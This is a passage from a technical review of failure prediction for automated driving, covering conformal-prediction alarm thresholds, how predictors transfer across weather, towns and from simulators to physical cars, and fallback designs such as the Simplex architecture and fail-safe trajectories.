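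| 0.1% | 999 | 47 million km |

With the minimum number of failures, the threshold is the lowest score among them, so one unusual failure can determine it. In *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021) suggest using about 50% more failures than the minimum, which is 29 for a 5% miss rate. They also proved that, with n failures and a target miss rate of ε, any rule that compares only the order of the scores has a false positive rate of at least 1 − (n + 1)ε. With such a rule, a developer who has nine failures and wants a 5% miss rate must accept alarms in at least half of all safe situations.

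Once there are enough failures, this limit falls to zero, but the actual false positive rate can still be high because the threshold comes from the failures alone, regardless of how many safe moments score above it. Luo and colleagues showed this by replacing the risk score of an object-picking robot with random numbers. The miss rate stayed within its limit, but the false positive rate was between 90% and 95%. With the original score, the false positive rate was 11% at a 5% miss rate. It can be much higher in driving, as it was for REDOUBT at the same miss rate.

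### Warnings for human drivers

Luo and colleagues also tested the method on recordings of human driving, using a system designed to warn the driver when another road user would come too close. An existing prediction network, Trajectron++, forecast all road users' movements. The score was the predicted distance to the other road user, weighted so that those along the car's direction of travel counted as closer than those to the side. Lower scores mean more danger here, so the ranking is reversed, but the same argument applies.

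They used 952 nuScenes scenes of 20 seconds each and about 16,000 scenes of 25 seconds from a dataset released by Lyft. Trajectories within a scene are related, so they drew only one from each. That left 50 to 70 unsafe examples for setting the threshold on nuScenes and about 50 on the Lyft data. Their version of the rule guarantees a miss rate of at most ε + 1/(n + 1), so setting ε to 5% with 50 examples gives a limit of about 7%. Over 100 random splits of the data, the average miss rate stayed within the limit at every setting of ε, and the false positive rate on nuScenes was well below 1%.

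The low false positive rate is encouraging, but it is probably due largely to the task. The unsafe events were close approaches, not crashes or errors by a driving policy, and it is fairly easy to predict how far away a visible car will be a short time later. The random splits also made the old and new examples exchangeable by design. The experiment therefore confirms that the mathematics works on real scores, but it does not test whether next year's failures will resemble those recorded this year.

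### A guarantee on average or for one predictor

The 5% in the example is an average over all the sets of 99 failures a developer might have collected, but a real developer has only one set. In the Lyft test, the variance of the miss rate between splits was 0.0014 at a setting of 6%. That is a standard deviation of 3.7 percentage points, so a miss rate near 10% in a single split would not be unusual, although Luo and colleagues call the variance very low. Some of this variation probably came from the small number of unsafe test examples.

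Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025) point out in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* that the true miss rate follows a Beta distribution across calibration sets if the scores are independent. With 99 failures and the fifth-lowest score as the threshold, the true miss rate is above 5% for about 44% of possible calibration sets and above 8% for roughly 10%.

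A developer can lower the threshold to be more certain of meeting the miss-rate limit. Using the second-lowest of the 99 scores keeps the true miss rate at or below 5% for 96% of calibration sets, but causes more false alarms. A developer needs at least 59 failures for 95% confidence, compared with 19 for the average guarantee. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) describes an existing method of this kind, the Neyman-Pearson umbrella algorithm. *Distribution-Free Probabilistic Environmental Control Barrier Functions with Application to Adaptive Cruise Control* (2026) also uses a stricter guarantee, because its controller uses one fixed calibration set while driving.

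Farid, Snyder and colleagues (2022), in *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control*, built such a guarantee into the training of the predictor itself. They treat each complete run of a robot as one example. A run is an error if the robot fails without an earlier alarm, or if it succeeds despite an alarm. Training produces a probability distribution over the network's weights, from which the robot draws one predictor for each new environment. With a probability of at least 1 − δ over the training set of N environments:

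expected error ≤ training error + √{[D + ln(2√N / δ)] / (2N)}

D measures how far training has moved the distribution from its starting point, so the added term is larger for a predictor that has adapted too closely to its training runs. With δ = 1%, the term is 19.5 percentage points for 100 environments and 2.2 points for 10,000, even when D = 0.

The team tested this on a drone that avoids obstacles using depth images. The drone needs about half a second to stop, so the alarm had to come at least that long before a crash. They trained the starting distribution on 10,000 simulated environments and the final one on another 10,000. The formula gave an upper bound on errors of 12.8% of flights, and the measured rate in simulation was 10.1%. When other obstacles hid some of the dangerous ones, the bound was 15.4% and the measured rate was 12.5%. In 30 flights with a real drone, the predictor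 caught all 11 coming crashes and raised three false alarms.

When failures are rare, a limit on total errors, like accuracy, is a poor guide to the miss rate. Farid and colleagues therefore derived separate limits for the miss rate and the false positive rate. Conformal prediction on failures alone does not provide both. The limits depend on how many runs in the data have the rarer outcome. A driving policy that fails in one run out of 1,000 would produce only about 20 failures in 20,000 runs, and Farid and colleagues acknowledge that meaningful guarantees for such a policy may require a very large number of runs.

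Luo and colleagues argue that a guarantee for a particular predictor needs on the order of 1/ε² failures. Their formula, ln(1/δ) / (2ε²), gives about 600 for a 5% miss rate at 95% confidence. The figure of 59 is much lower because it comes from exact probabilities and a threshold set at the lowest recorded score, so that no failure in the calibration data is missed.

*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026), a study of robots, tests candidate thresholds against one limit on false alarms and another on failures without a sufficiently early alarm. It does this without retraining the predictor. If no threshold passes both tests, the method selects none, which means that the scores are not good enough or there are too few recorded runs for the guarantee.

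### When new failures differ from the recorded ones

The threshold depends only on failures, so a developer can calibrate it on data in which failures are far more common than on the road. Luo and colleagues simulated this by deleting safe examples, and the results hardly changed. The failures in the calibration data still have to be representative of those on the road.

A software update can break that condition even if it makes the car safer. Suppose the old policy fails 100 times in a million kilometres and the predictor misses five of those failures. Engineers then fix a fault that caused 60 of the failures, all of which the predictor caught. The predictor still misses five failures per million kilometres, but out of 40, so its miss rate rises from 5% to 12.5%. The developer would have to collect new failures to restore the guarantee, which takes longer as the policy improves.

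Weather causes a similar problem, because an overall miss rate of 5% can hide large differences between conditions. If nine out of ten failures happen by day, a predictor could miss 2% of those and 32% of the failures at night and still average 5%. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, measured such a gap for a camera system that detects objects, a simpler task than predicting failures. With a threshold set on clear days to miss at most 20% of objects, the system missed 28% to 36% at night. Separate night thresholds brought the miss rate back to 20%, but with 43 to 117 false detections per image.

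Separate thresholds also require the car to identify the current conditions, and the team's camera-based weather estimators could not reliably recognize fog. Each threshold must also be set using failures from its own condition. Four kinds of weather on three kinds of road make 12 combinations, and guaranteeing a 5% miss rate in each would take at least 228 failures.

*Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* provides the clearest driving test of a conformal threshold on new situations. Its monitor predicts whether a planned path would lead to a collision within 2.5 seconds. The paper calibrates the monitor in CARLA for a 10% miss rate and tests it on scenarios outside the calibration data. With a single threshold for unsafe paths, the monitor missed 22.5% of them using one vision-language model and 19.5% using another, about twice the target.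 A version that gives more weight to recorded scenes resembling the current one missed 10.4% and 11.6%. But its false positive rates were 51.8% and 44.5%, up from 27.7% and 30.4%, and the results were sensitive to the settings that define which scenes count as similar.

That study also treated individual frames as examples, although the team acknowledges that frames from the same drive are correlated. Ignoring this correlation can make a guarantee look far stronger than it is. The motorway test by Cheng and colleagues contained 1,242 dangerous frames, which would be enough to guarantee a miss rate below 0.1% if the frames were independent. But they came from only 25 crashes, and with 25 separate failures the lowest miss rate that can be guaranteed is 1/26, or 3.8%. Feldman and colleagues avoid the problem by taking one state from each failed run, at the moment when a human observer would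 have stopped the robot. A fleet operator could do the same with safety drivers' takeovers, if it first removed the unnecessary ones.

A company with thousands of cars also has to consider correlation between future failures, because a 5% miss rate could mean that alarms in many of its cars miss failures on the same foggy morning. Luo and colleagues note that a driver who has at most one collision in a lifetime need not care whether misses cluster.

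### Thresholds that change during use

Some recent methods adjust the threshold as conditions change. In a simple version, the vehicle updates its threshold θ after every failure, with m equal to 1 if it missed the failure and 0 if it raised an alarm:

new θ = θ − η(m − ε)

With a target ε of 10% and a step size η of 0.05, a miss lowers the threshold by 0.045 and a correct alarm raises it by 0.005. These changes balance when the vehicle misses one failure in ten. The miss rate moves toward this target even if the kinds of failures change, because the threshold keeps falling while misses are too frequent. If scores lie between 0 and 1, the average miss rate after T failures is within (1 + η) / (ηT) of the target. After 100 failures, which would take 4.7 million km at the disengagement rate used above, the margin is still 21 percentage points. A larger step would narrow the margin but make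 the threshold jump more after each failure.

*Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) compares fixed and adaptive thresholds on multiple-choice questions, where the right answer is always available afterwards. After a change of subject, the fixed threshold left out the correct answer 48.6% of the time. The adaptive one left it out 10.7% of the time, close to its 10% target, but it did so by keeping an average of 8.89 of the ten options, which in a car would be equivalent to an alarm that is almost always on.

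*Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments* (2026) weights errors by the harm they cause, so a dangerous violation leads to a larger correction than a trivial one does. This suits driving better than counting every miss equally, but the system still has to make errors before it can correct for them.

When an alarm makes a car brake or a safety driver takes over, nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. Farid and colleagues found out for their drone by flying the same course again without the predictor, but nobody can recreate the same situation at a real junction. At best, a company could replay the event in simulation, as Yang and colleagues did with bus takeovers.

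Other methods correct for a change without waiting for new failures, but they require some information about the change. *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (2026) covers test data that differ from the calibration data, provided the developer already has weights for how much more or less common each situation has become. Weights cannot correct for a road user that never appears in the recordings. Rahaman and Deshmukh (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, use a generative model to represent the changed environment and widen their safety margins to allow for the model's errors. They tested this in a simulator, where the size of those errors is much easier to establish than on a public road.

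A threshold can also vary over time without limiting misses. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* sets a different threshold for each step of a robot's task using only successful runs, so its guarantee covers false alarms, not misses. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) also calibrates on normal runs, and warns that correlated data, worn hardware and drifting sensors weaken the guarantee. *Predictive Conformal Slip Monitoring* (2026) tried a rolling threshold on data from 19 racing drivers. The threshold flagged 15.3% of samples on average but predicted essentially none of the 14 recorded incidents.

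## Transfer to new routes, weather and physical cars

A failure predictor learns from particular streets and weather, with one version of a driving policy in control. The patterns it finds may not hold in a new town, in the first snow of winter, after a software update, or when developers move the predictor from a simulator to a physical car. How researchers split their data between training and testing largely determines whether a test reveals this.

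### Which learned patterns break

Scenery and manoeuvres that predict failures in one place may not predict them in another. The BMW predictor learned from German roads, where left turns usually cross oncoming traffic. In Britain and Japan, where people drive on the left, right turns usually do, so the same predictor could raise alarms on left turns instead of right turns.

Another problem with predictors based on reconstruction error is that a street can look new to the autoencoder even if the policy drives well there. Kuhn describes an experiment by Richter and Roy, who trained an autoencoder on images from the buildings where a small radio-controlled car had learned to drive. The autoencoder identified every unfamiliar hallway as new, and the car avoided collisions by switching to a slower, safer driving strategy. But the new buildings often looked drastically different, for example because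 their floors were another colour. Kuhn points out that real roads look more alike and that the new element is often a single object that soon disappears.

New weather or light changes both the images and the way people drive. A predictor that associates slow driving with disengagements, as the motion-only BMW version did, might raise alarms throughout a snowy day if its training data came mostly from summer. In another study that Kuhn reviews, Amini and colleagues built a steering network that also measures how unusual an image is. It detected 97% of images taken at times of day missing from its training data, but an unusual image does not necessarily mean that the car will steer badly.

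A new version of the policy fails in different ways. If engineers stop the planner from making contradictory plans, a predictor that relies on those contradictions loses its best signal. Predictors that use the policy's internal states are probably the most likely to stop working, because retraining can change what each internal number represents, while a planned path remains a list of positions in metres.

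Moving from a simulator to a physical car adds camera noise, flickering light and a delay between a command and the car's response, so a score that indicated a likely failure in the simulator may be normal on a real road.

### A shifted threshold or a worse ranking

A predictor can fail in a new setting because all its scores have moved, or because it no longer ranks dangerous moments above safe ones. In an invented example, a developer sets the alarm threshold at 0.45 on dry roads and then tests the predictor in rain and at night:

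| Condition | Scores of safe moments | Scores before failures | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 | 1.00 |
| Rain | 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 | 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 | 1.00 |
| Night | 0.3, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 | 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.75 |

At the old threshold, the predictor gets the same poor results in rain as at night. In each condition, it catches all three failures but also raises an alarm in two of the four safe moments. Changing the threshold to 0.65 removes both false alarms in rain without missing any failures. At night, the same change removes one false alarm but misses one failure. No threshold separates the night failures from the safe moments, so the developer would need a better predictor.

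A transfer test should therefore report AUROC in the new condition, along with the miss rate and false positive rate at the original threshold. It should calculate these separately for each condition, because pooling the dry and rainy moments gives an AUROC of 0.96 even though the ranking is perfect within each.

Precision is a poor measure of transfer because it depends on how often the policy fails. *DriveVLM-RL* (2026) tested three driving policies, all trained in one CARLA town, in four other towns, where they completed an average of 14.3%, 6.8% and 5.8% of their tasks. The weakest policy failed about 94% of the time, so a predictor that raised alarms in randomly chosen drives would have about that precision.

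### How a random split hides the problem

Researchers often assign examples to the training and test sets at random. For driving data, this can put almost the same moment in both. Each of Kuhn's three-second windows contains 30 readings and shares 29 of them with the next window. If someone assigned 80% of such windows to training at random, a test window with a neighbour on each side would have at least one of them in the training set with a probability of:

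1 − 0.2² = 96%

A network could then score well by remembering the recording. Keeping all frames from one drive together prevents this, but cars often repeat the same roads. Splitting by route or city removes more of the overlap:

| Split | What training and test data still share | What a good score demonstrates |
|---|---|---|
| Frame or window | Nearly identical moments | Little beyond memory of the recordings |
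| Drive | Streets and usually the software version | Success on another pass through known places |
| Route | The city and its traffic habits | Success on new streets nearby |
| City | Usually the vehicle and the policy | Success in a new place |

None of these splits tests a software update unless the researchers also divide the data by date.

Kuhn trained on 80% of the BMW data and counted the test data in whole ten-second sequences, so he apparently kept all windows from a sequence in the same set. He does not describe splitting the data by drive, day or street, and one drive could have produced several disengagements. As with windows, if three disengagements happened at the same junction and one is in the test set, the probability that at least one of the others is in the training set is about 96%.

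The planned trajectories carried a further risk because BMW recorded them in world coordinates. Kuhn rotated each sample so that the car's latest direction was always the same, which stopped the network from learning, for example, that failures happen when driving north. His description of this step does not mention subtracting the car's position. He may well have done so, but if he did not, the network could have used the coordinates to identify which street the car was on.

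The other main studies separate training and test data with varying strictness. Sharifi and colleagues trained on the earlier part of each simulated episode and tested on the later part. Stocco and colleagues tested SelfOracle in new weather, but on the same tracks used to train it on normal driving. Cheng and colleagues trained and tested on separate drives of the same two scenarios. Liang, Lou and colleagues trained and tested on different CARLA routes, but used the test routes to choose their alarm thresholds.

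Advani and colleagues were the most careful about leakage. They grouped the VAD data by scene and the lane-mapping data by source recording, and set every threshold before calculating any validation result. But a nuScenes scene lasts only 20 seconds, and two scenes can show the same street. Advani and colleagues acknowledge that their results still need testing on other data sets and under other changes in the data.

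### One track in a simulator and on the floor

In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) compared a simulated car with a one-sixteenth-scale physical car. The physical track was 11 metres long and 52 centimetres wide, with one left and three right bends. The team rebuilt it in the simulator from a photograph and matched the camera's position, lens and frame rate. Both cars drove at up to 5 km/h, without traffic.

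They used the same three steering networks as the original SelfOracle study (DAVE-2, Chauffeur and Epoch). For each network, they trained one copy on 30 hand-driven laps in the simulator and another on 30 laps of the physical track. All six copies then drove 50 laps without leaving the road. The comparison therefore covers both training and driving in each environment, but does not show how a network trained in the simulator would steer the physical car.

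In normal driving, steering angles were statistically indistinguishable between the two environments, but the cars' paths differed because the physical cars made sharper and more frequent corrections. A predictor that used only steering angles would therefore have seemed ready to transfer, but one that used the car's position would have received different data.

The team then altered the camera images during driving with 19 kinds of corruption, such as blur, noise and artificial fog, each at five strengths. With three networks, this gave 285 one-lap runs in each environment:

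| Result of the lap | Simulator | Physical car |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed on the track | 88 | 79 |
| Left the track but recovered | 45 | 15 |
| Left the track for good | 152 | 191 |

The physical car had only slightly more failures than the simulator, 206 compared with 197, but far more of them were severe. With altered brightness, contrast or colour saturation, 18 of 45 simulated laps succeeded, compared with 7 of 45 physical ones. With reduced image resolution, the physical car did slightly better, completing 35 laps to the simulator's 30. A predictor trained on simulated failures would therefore learn from too few failures caused by light and too many minor excursions.

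The result reversed for adversarial patterns, which are small image changes designed to make the network steer wrongly. Four of 36 simulated laps succeeded, compared with 14 of 36 physical laps. Stocco and colleagues suggest that noise in real images disrupts the patterns.

### What happened to the uncertainty score

Monte Carlo dropout was the only failure signal in this comparison. The team did not test SelfOracle or any other autoencoder, and did not measure how long before a failure the uncertainty rose. The experiment therefore provides no recall or lead time to compare between the two environments.

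In normal driving, dropout uncertainty was higher on the physical car than in the simulator for all three networks. The difference was negligible for DAVE-2, small for Chauffeur and large for Epoch. An alarm threshold set in the simulator would probably cause extra false alarms on the physical car, at least with Epoch. It is unknown whether uncertainty on the physical car was still higher in dangerous moments than in safe ones.

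Stocco and colleagues also asked whether uncertainty in the simulator could identify set-ups that pass there but fail on the physical car. There were 86 set-ups that had passed in simulation, and 25 of them failed physically. The team flagged a set-up if its uncertainty exceeded the median of all simulated runs:

| | Failed on the physical car | Passed on the physical car |
|---|---|---|
| High uncertainty in the simulator | 21 | 21 |
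| Low uncertainty in the simulator | 4 | 40 |

Recall was 84% and the false positive rate was 34%. The signal was clearest with DAVE-2, where it flagged 14 of 16 failures and 4 of 21 safe set-ups. Only one set-up failed with Epoch, so that result means little. The distance from the centre of the simulated track did not help to choose the physical tests, although Sharifi and colleagues later forecast this distance successfully within a simulator.

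The paper claims that engineers could skip 51% of the physical runs while missing only 5% of the severe failures. They would actually miss 4 of the 21 severe failures, or 19%. The paper gets 5% by dividing those 4 by all 86 set-ups. The claimed saving of about 13 hours is also too high, because 44 skipped runs at five minutes each would take less than four hours. The method is still a sensible way to decide which physical tests to run first, but it makes only one forecast per set-up, before the physical car moves, so it cannot give warnings during a drive.

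### Combining two simulators

*Mind the Gap!* recommended using several simulators with different weaknesses. *Two is Better Than One* (2023) tested this for lane-keeping with a method called digital siblings, which runs the same driving network on the same roads in two general-purpose simulators and prioritizes failures that occur in both. This makes an error in one simulator's graphics or physics less likely to count as a failure of the network.

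The two simulators together predicted the network's failures better than either did alone. However, those failures occurred in a digital twin, a third simulation built to match a particular physical car. The result therefore shows better agreement between simulations. *Mind the Gap!* found the remaining step, from simulation to the real car, difficult. As in that study, the method predicts which roads will cause trouble but does not give warnings during the drive.

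Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, looked for the cause of the gap. They drove a small car with a camera and a laser depth sensor around obstacles in two rooms and compared four kinds of test:

| Test | Movement | What the sensors supply |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Simulated | Simulated data |
| Vehicle in the loop | Physical car | Simulated data |
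| Mixed reality | Physical car | Real data with virtual objects added |
| Real world | Physical car | Real data |

Differences in what the car perceived affected its behaviour more than differences in how it moved, and mixed reality reproduced real failures best. The tests covered an end-to-end and a modular driving system, but no failure predictor. The results suggest that predictors' camera-based scores need the most checking when they are moved from simulation to a physical car. Motion-based scores are only partly protected from the change, because a policy that misreads real images will also drive differently.

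Developers could run that check fairly safely in mixed reality. They could place a virtual obstacle in the real camera image, let the physical car fail to avoid it, and record whether the alarm came before the failure.

### Recent tests across weather and towns

Two studies from 2026 measured how a threshold performs when conditions change. The monitor in *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* missed unsafe paths at about twice its target rate in new CARLA scenarios, and the object detector tested by Taylor and colleagues exceeded its miss limit at night. In both studies, recalibration brought the miss rate back to or near the target, but it caused many false alarms and did not make the underlying scores better at separating the cases. Neither result includes an AUROC before and after the change, so it is hard to tell how much of the original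 drop in performance came from a shifted threshold and how much from worse ranking.

Evidence about the driving policies themselves is less reassuring. *Fail2Drive* (2026) tested seven recent driving models in CARLA on pairs of scenarios, one familiar and one altered. It found widespread overfitting and shortcut learning, meaning that the models relied on cues that happened to work in training. A failure predictor trained on a policy's failures in familiar scenarios could also learn shortcuts. The same pairs would work well for testing predictors, because researchers could easily trace a change in a predictor's score to the alteration.

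A new town can also change which failures matter. In *DriveVLM-RL*, the policy with the lowest success rate in unfamiliar towns also had the slowest collisions, averaging 4.9 km/h compared with about 11 km/h for the other two policies. A predictor that counts every unfinished trip as a failure would rate this policy worst, while one trained on severe crashes might rate it best.

### Retraining and rendering

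Retraining is the most direct remedy if the developer has data from the new setting. Richter and Roy retrained their autoencoder on images from the new buildings. It then classified those buildings as familiar, and the car could drive faster there without additional collisions. Confidence-driven retraining also removed most of SelfOracle's false alarms, but only on tracks it had already been trained on. Both methods train an autoencoder to recognize normal scenes, whereas a predictor trained on failures needs new examples of failure. The EvoEye search supplied these only within its original two scenarios, where AUROC rose by less than 0.03.

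Neural rendering can reduce the cost of labelling real images. The physical car in *Mind the Gap!* could not measure its distance from the centre of the track, so the team estimated it in three steps:

1. They trained CycleGAN, an image-translation network, on about 5,400 simulated and 6,600 real images. The images did not have to show matching scenes.
2. They translated simulated images, whose distance from the centre was known exactly, into realistic ones.
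3. They trained another network to estimate the distance from the translated images and applied it to the real camera.

On real images that the team had labelled by hand, the average error was 2.34 centimetres, or about 4% of the track's width. The method could give a failure predictor thousands of labels from a physical car, but it is least precise near the point where a failure begins. On the team's scale, the lane's edge is at 2 and a failure begins at 2.22. The average error at the outer edge was 0.26, so a car there could receive the wrong label. The test used the same track as the training images, so it does not establish that the estimates work on another one.

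In a 2023 extension of earlier work, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella found that translating simulator images brought a driving network's predictions close to those on real data sets. This supports using translation to narrow the perception gap between simulation and reality, but similar steering predictions do not guarantee similar failure scores.

### Inputs that change less between places

Developers can also choose inputs that vary less. Rotating a planned path into the car's own frame removes the compass direction, and measuring positions relative to the car removes the map coordinates. Distances to other road users should transfer better than pixels if perception still works. These inputs still reflect some local driving habits, because a two-second gap may be normal in one city and unusually large in another.

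A network can also learn features that reveal less about the location. *Dreaming Across Towns* (2026) trained a driving policy in two CARLA towns, with an added objective that made the town harder to identify from the policy's internal features. The policy then drove in two other towns, always at midday in clear weather and without traffic. The paper warns that making two towns harder to tell apart does not prove that the features will stay the same in any other town.

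This kind of training could also remove information that is useful to a failure predictor. If one town has more failures because it has more roundabouts, the features that identify the town also help predict failures. A developer would have to check that AUROC within each town did not fall.

### Fleets and software versions

Fridman and colleagues tested their Arguing Machines method on Teslas. Kuhn later rebuilt it and tested it on BMW recordings, where it did little better than chance. This is the closest thing to a test of transfer between manufacturers, but Kuhn trained a new steering network, so it tests whether the method transfers rather than whether a trained predictor does.

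Neither team ran its trained predictor on the other manufacturer's cars. To do so, they would run the predictor on the second fleet with its threshold unchanged, then again after recalibrating it and after retraining it. Comparing the three results would show whether errors came from a shifted threshold or from worse ranking, and how much new data the second manufacturer needs. The teams would need access to private logs and would have to convert the inputs. For example, BMW's software plans 30 points over three seconds, while VAD plans six.

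A test across software versions would be easier, because one company holds all the recordings. Kuhn added another month of driving when he built the trajectory-based predictor, but he pooled it with the older data before splitting the data into training and test sets. If the software had changed by then, he could have measured how well the predictor works after an update by training on the earlier months and testing on the added one.

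## Takeover requests, fallback controllers and minimal-risk manoeuvres

Responses to an alarm range from slowing slightly to stopping in the middle of the road. They differ in how much warning they need and how serious the consequences of a false alarm are.

### Responses in order of severity

Slowing down is the mildest response. A car braking gently at 2 m/s² needs 2.8 seconds to go from 50 to 30 km/h. An emergency stop at 6 m/s² then takes 6 metres, compared with 16 metres from 50 km/h. A false alarm delays the passengers by a few seconds, although repeated braking for no visible reason may surprise the driver behind.

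Asking a remote operator takes much longer. In the experiments on remote operators, people needed 7 to 20 seconds of video to understand a traffic scene, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 97 to 278 metres. The request therefore suits a car that has already stopped or is crawling, for example in front of a blocked lane. A false request causes only a short wait, but it uses an operator's time. In a fleet of 1,000 cars where each request takes 30 seconds, one request per car per hour would keep about eight operators busy on average. At 30 false alarms per car per hour, the rate RiskMonitor-G had on nuScenes, 250 would be busy. Requests can also arrive together. If a power cut makes 200 cars ask for help at once and 20 operators are on duty, each spending 30 seconds per request, the last car waits four and a half minutes before anyone looks at its cameras.

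Takeover studies recommend giving the person in the driver's seat roughly 5 to 15 seconds to respond to a takeover request. A false alarm interrupts that person and makes them less likely to trust the next request. It may also hand the car to someone who has not yet understood the traffic.

A simpler controller can take over in a fraction of a second, but the warning must still come early enough for it to complete its manoeuvre. An emergency stop from 50 km/h needs about 1.4 seconds of warning. A false alarm slows the ride for a while if the controller can keep driving, but causes an abrupt stop if it can only brake.

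Pulling over requires a gap in the traffic. At 100 km/h, a calm lane change takes about four seconds and braking to a stop at 3 m/s² takes about nine more, so the car needs at least 13 seconds after a gap appears. A false alarm makes the car cross a lane, stop on the shoulder and later rejoin fast traffic from a standstill.

Stopping in lane at 4 m/s² takes 3.5 seconds from 50 km/h and 6.9 seconds from 100 km/h. It requires little planning and no gap in another lane, so a badly damaged vehicle may still be able to do it. But a false alarm leaves the car stationary in moving traffic, where another vehicle may hit it.

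### The Simplex design

A developer can let an unproven policy drive if something simpler is always ready to take over. The standard form of this idea is the Simplex architecture. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first proposed it for testing new controllers on safety-critical systems. It has three parts:

- a complex controller that performs well but comes without a safety guarantee, such as an end-to-end planner
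- a simple controller that engineers have verified, which typically brings the system to a halt or performs another basic safe operation
- a checker that decides which of the two is in control.

*Certified Control* (2021) gives the example of the Boeing 777. Its main controller is highly optimized, while a secondary controller, based on the control laws of the older 747, keeps the aircraft within the limits of the earlier design.

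Engineers then have to verify only the checker, the switch and the simple controller. The main controller could be a neural network or even a human pilot, as *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) points out. This approach suits driving policies with billions of possible inputs, but it makes the vehicle's safety depend on the checker choosing the right controller in time.

*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces advance verification of the backup controller with checks during operation, so the backup can also be a neural network. In one case study, neural networks provably prevented collisions in groups of simulated F-16 aircraft, even though they occasionally issued unsafe commands.

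A vehicle can also have several backup controllers. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) uses two, ranked by preference. The first avoids collisions and still reaches a set goal. If the conditions for reaching that goal no longer hold, the second takes over and only has to avoid a collision. Each switch happens slightly before the relevant condition fails.

### Switching while recovery is still possible

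A car travelling at 72 km/h, 10 metres behind a stationary lorry, has not crashed, but braking can no longer prevent a crash. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines two sets of states that capture this difference. Admissible states break no safety limit. Recoverable states are the admissible states from which the simple controller can keep the system safe. The checker has to switch to the simple controller before the car leaves the recoverable set, even though the car has not yet broken a safety limit.

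If the backup can only brake and the obstacle is stationary, a state is recoverable when the distance to the obstacle is at least the car's speed multiplied by the minimum lead time for automatic braking. With the same 0.2-second response time and 6 m/s² braking as before, a car travelling at 72 km/h (20 m/s) needs 37.3 metres.

The checker must also allow for what the main policy could do before the next check. If the checker runs ten times a second and the car can accelerate at 3 m/s², the car may cover another 2 metres and gain speed between checks. The checker must therefore switch to the backup 40.4 metres from the lorry. If it switches at 30 metres, the car hits the lorry at about 34 km/h, even though the backup works perfectly.

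A failure predictor with a fixed three-second horizon does not adapt to this limit. In the same example, the last moment for braking is 1.9 seconds before impact at 72 km/h but 3.2 seconds at 130 km/h. The two checks can be combined so that the car could slow down early based on the predictor's score, and the distance calculation could determine the last moment to switch.

The calculation also depends on how the checker assumes other road users will move. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) describes a checker that calculates every position the car could reach under the main controller's command and switches to the fallback controller if any of them overlaps an obstacle or another vehicle's predicted path. The checker assumes that the other vehicle will keep its speed and direction for a short time. This is quick to compute, but the assumption fails when a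 car ahead brakes suddenly, which is when the check matters most.

The checker can return control to the main controller once the danger has passed. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) does so when the system is safe and stable. The condition for switching back should be stricter than the one for switching to the fallback, or control may flip between the two controllers several times a second.

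### Fail-safe trajectories

A fixed backup controller may have no good manoeuvre for a particular scene. Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020), in *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, instead compute a new emergency plan for each situation as the car drives. Their aim is legal safety, which means that the car never causes an accident as long as other road users do anything the traffic rules allow. A companion paper by Pek and Althoff, *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, describes the cycle:

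1. The ordinary planner proposes a path based on what other road users will most likely do.
2. A prediction tool calculates all the areas they could legally reach at each future moment.
3. The verifier finds the last point on the proposed path from which the car can still reach a safe state. The time until that point is the time-to-react.
4. It plans a fail-safe trajectory from there to a safe state, such as a standstill, that avoids all the areas from step 2.
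5. If this succeeds, the car may follow the proposed path as far as that point. If it fails, the car continues on its previously verified path, which already ends safely.

The safety argument is that the car starts at a standstill, which is safe, and at every later step either has a new verified plan or still has the previous one. It therefore never has to find an escape after danger has appeared.

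Braking is not always the escape that remains available longest. For a stationary obstacle, with speed v, reaction time δ, braking rate a, lane width w and sideways acceleration a_y, the minimum distances are:

braking: v × δ + v² / (2a)

swerving: v × [√(2w / a_y) + δ]

With the values Pek and Althoff used for their car (δ = 0.3 s, a = 4 m/s², w = 3.5 m and a_y = 8 m/s²), braking from 50 km/h requires 28 metres and swerving requires 17. The car can therefore wait longer to swerve than to brake, if the next lane is free.

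The researchers carried out 127 driving experiments with a BMW 7 Series. In one, they replaced the ordinary planner with a deliberately unsafe one that chose random speeds and made the car weave from side to side. The BMW drove towards a foam car without reacting to it, and the fail-safe trajectory stopped the BMW directly in front of the obstacle. In another, a simulated car cut in and braked hard, and the BMW swerved onto the shoulder. The BMW avoided a collision in every experiment, and each check took less than 40 milliseconds. The scenes were staged and had few road users, so they are better evidence that the car can drive fail-safe trajectories than of how often it will need them.

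To measure that, the team recorded four drives by a human on a 17-kilometre route near Munich in March 2019 and checked the driver's inputs afterwards. In the drive with the most interventions, the verifier did not approve 101 of 6,157 situations (1.6%). Pek and Althoff judged 47 of these interventions justified, mostly because the driver was following too closely. They judged the other 54 unjustified, mainly because the prediction tool lacked information about who had priority at junctions.

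The longest unjustified intervention would have lasted 1.75 seconds and slowed the car by 30%. The 54 cases must therefore have come from at least seven separate interruptions in under half an hour. That many would be noticeable, but each would have been mild because the car could resume its normal plan as soon as it found a verified one. The 47 interventions counted as justified include 18 that resulted from uncertainty in the car's own perception of the scene, so that count is generous.

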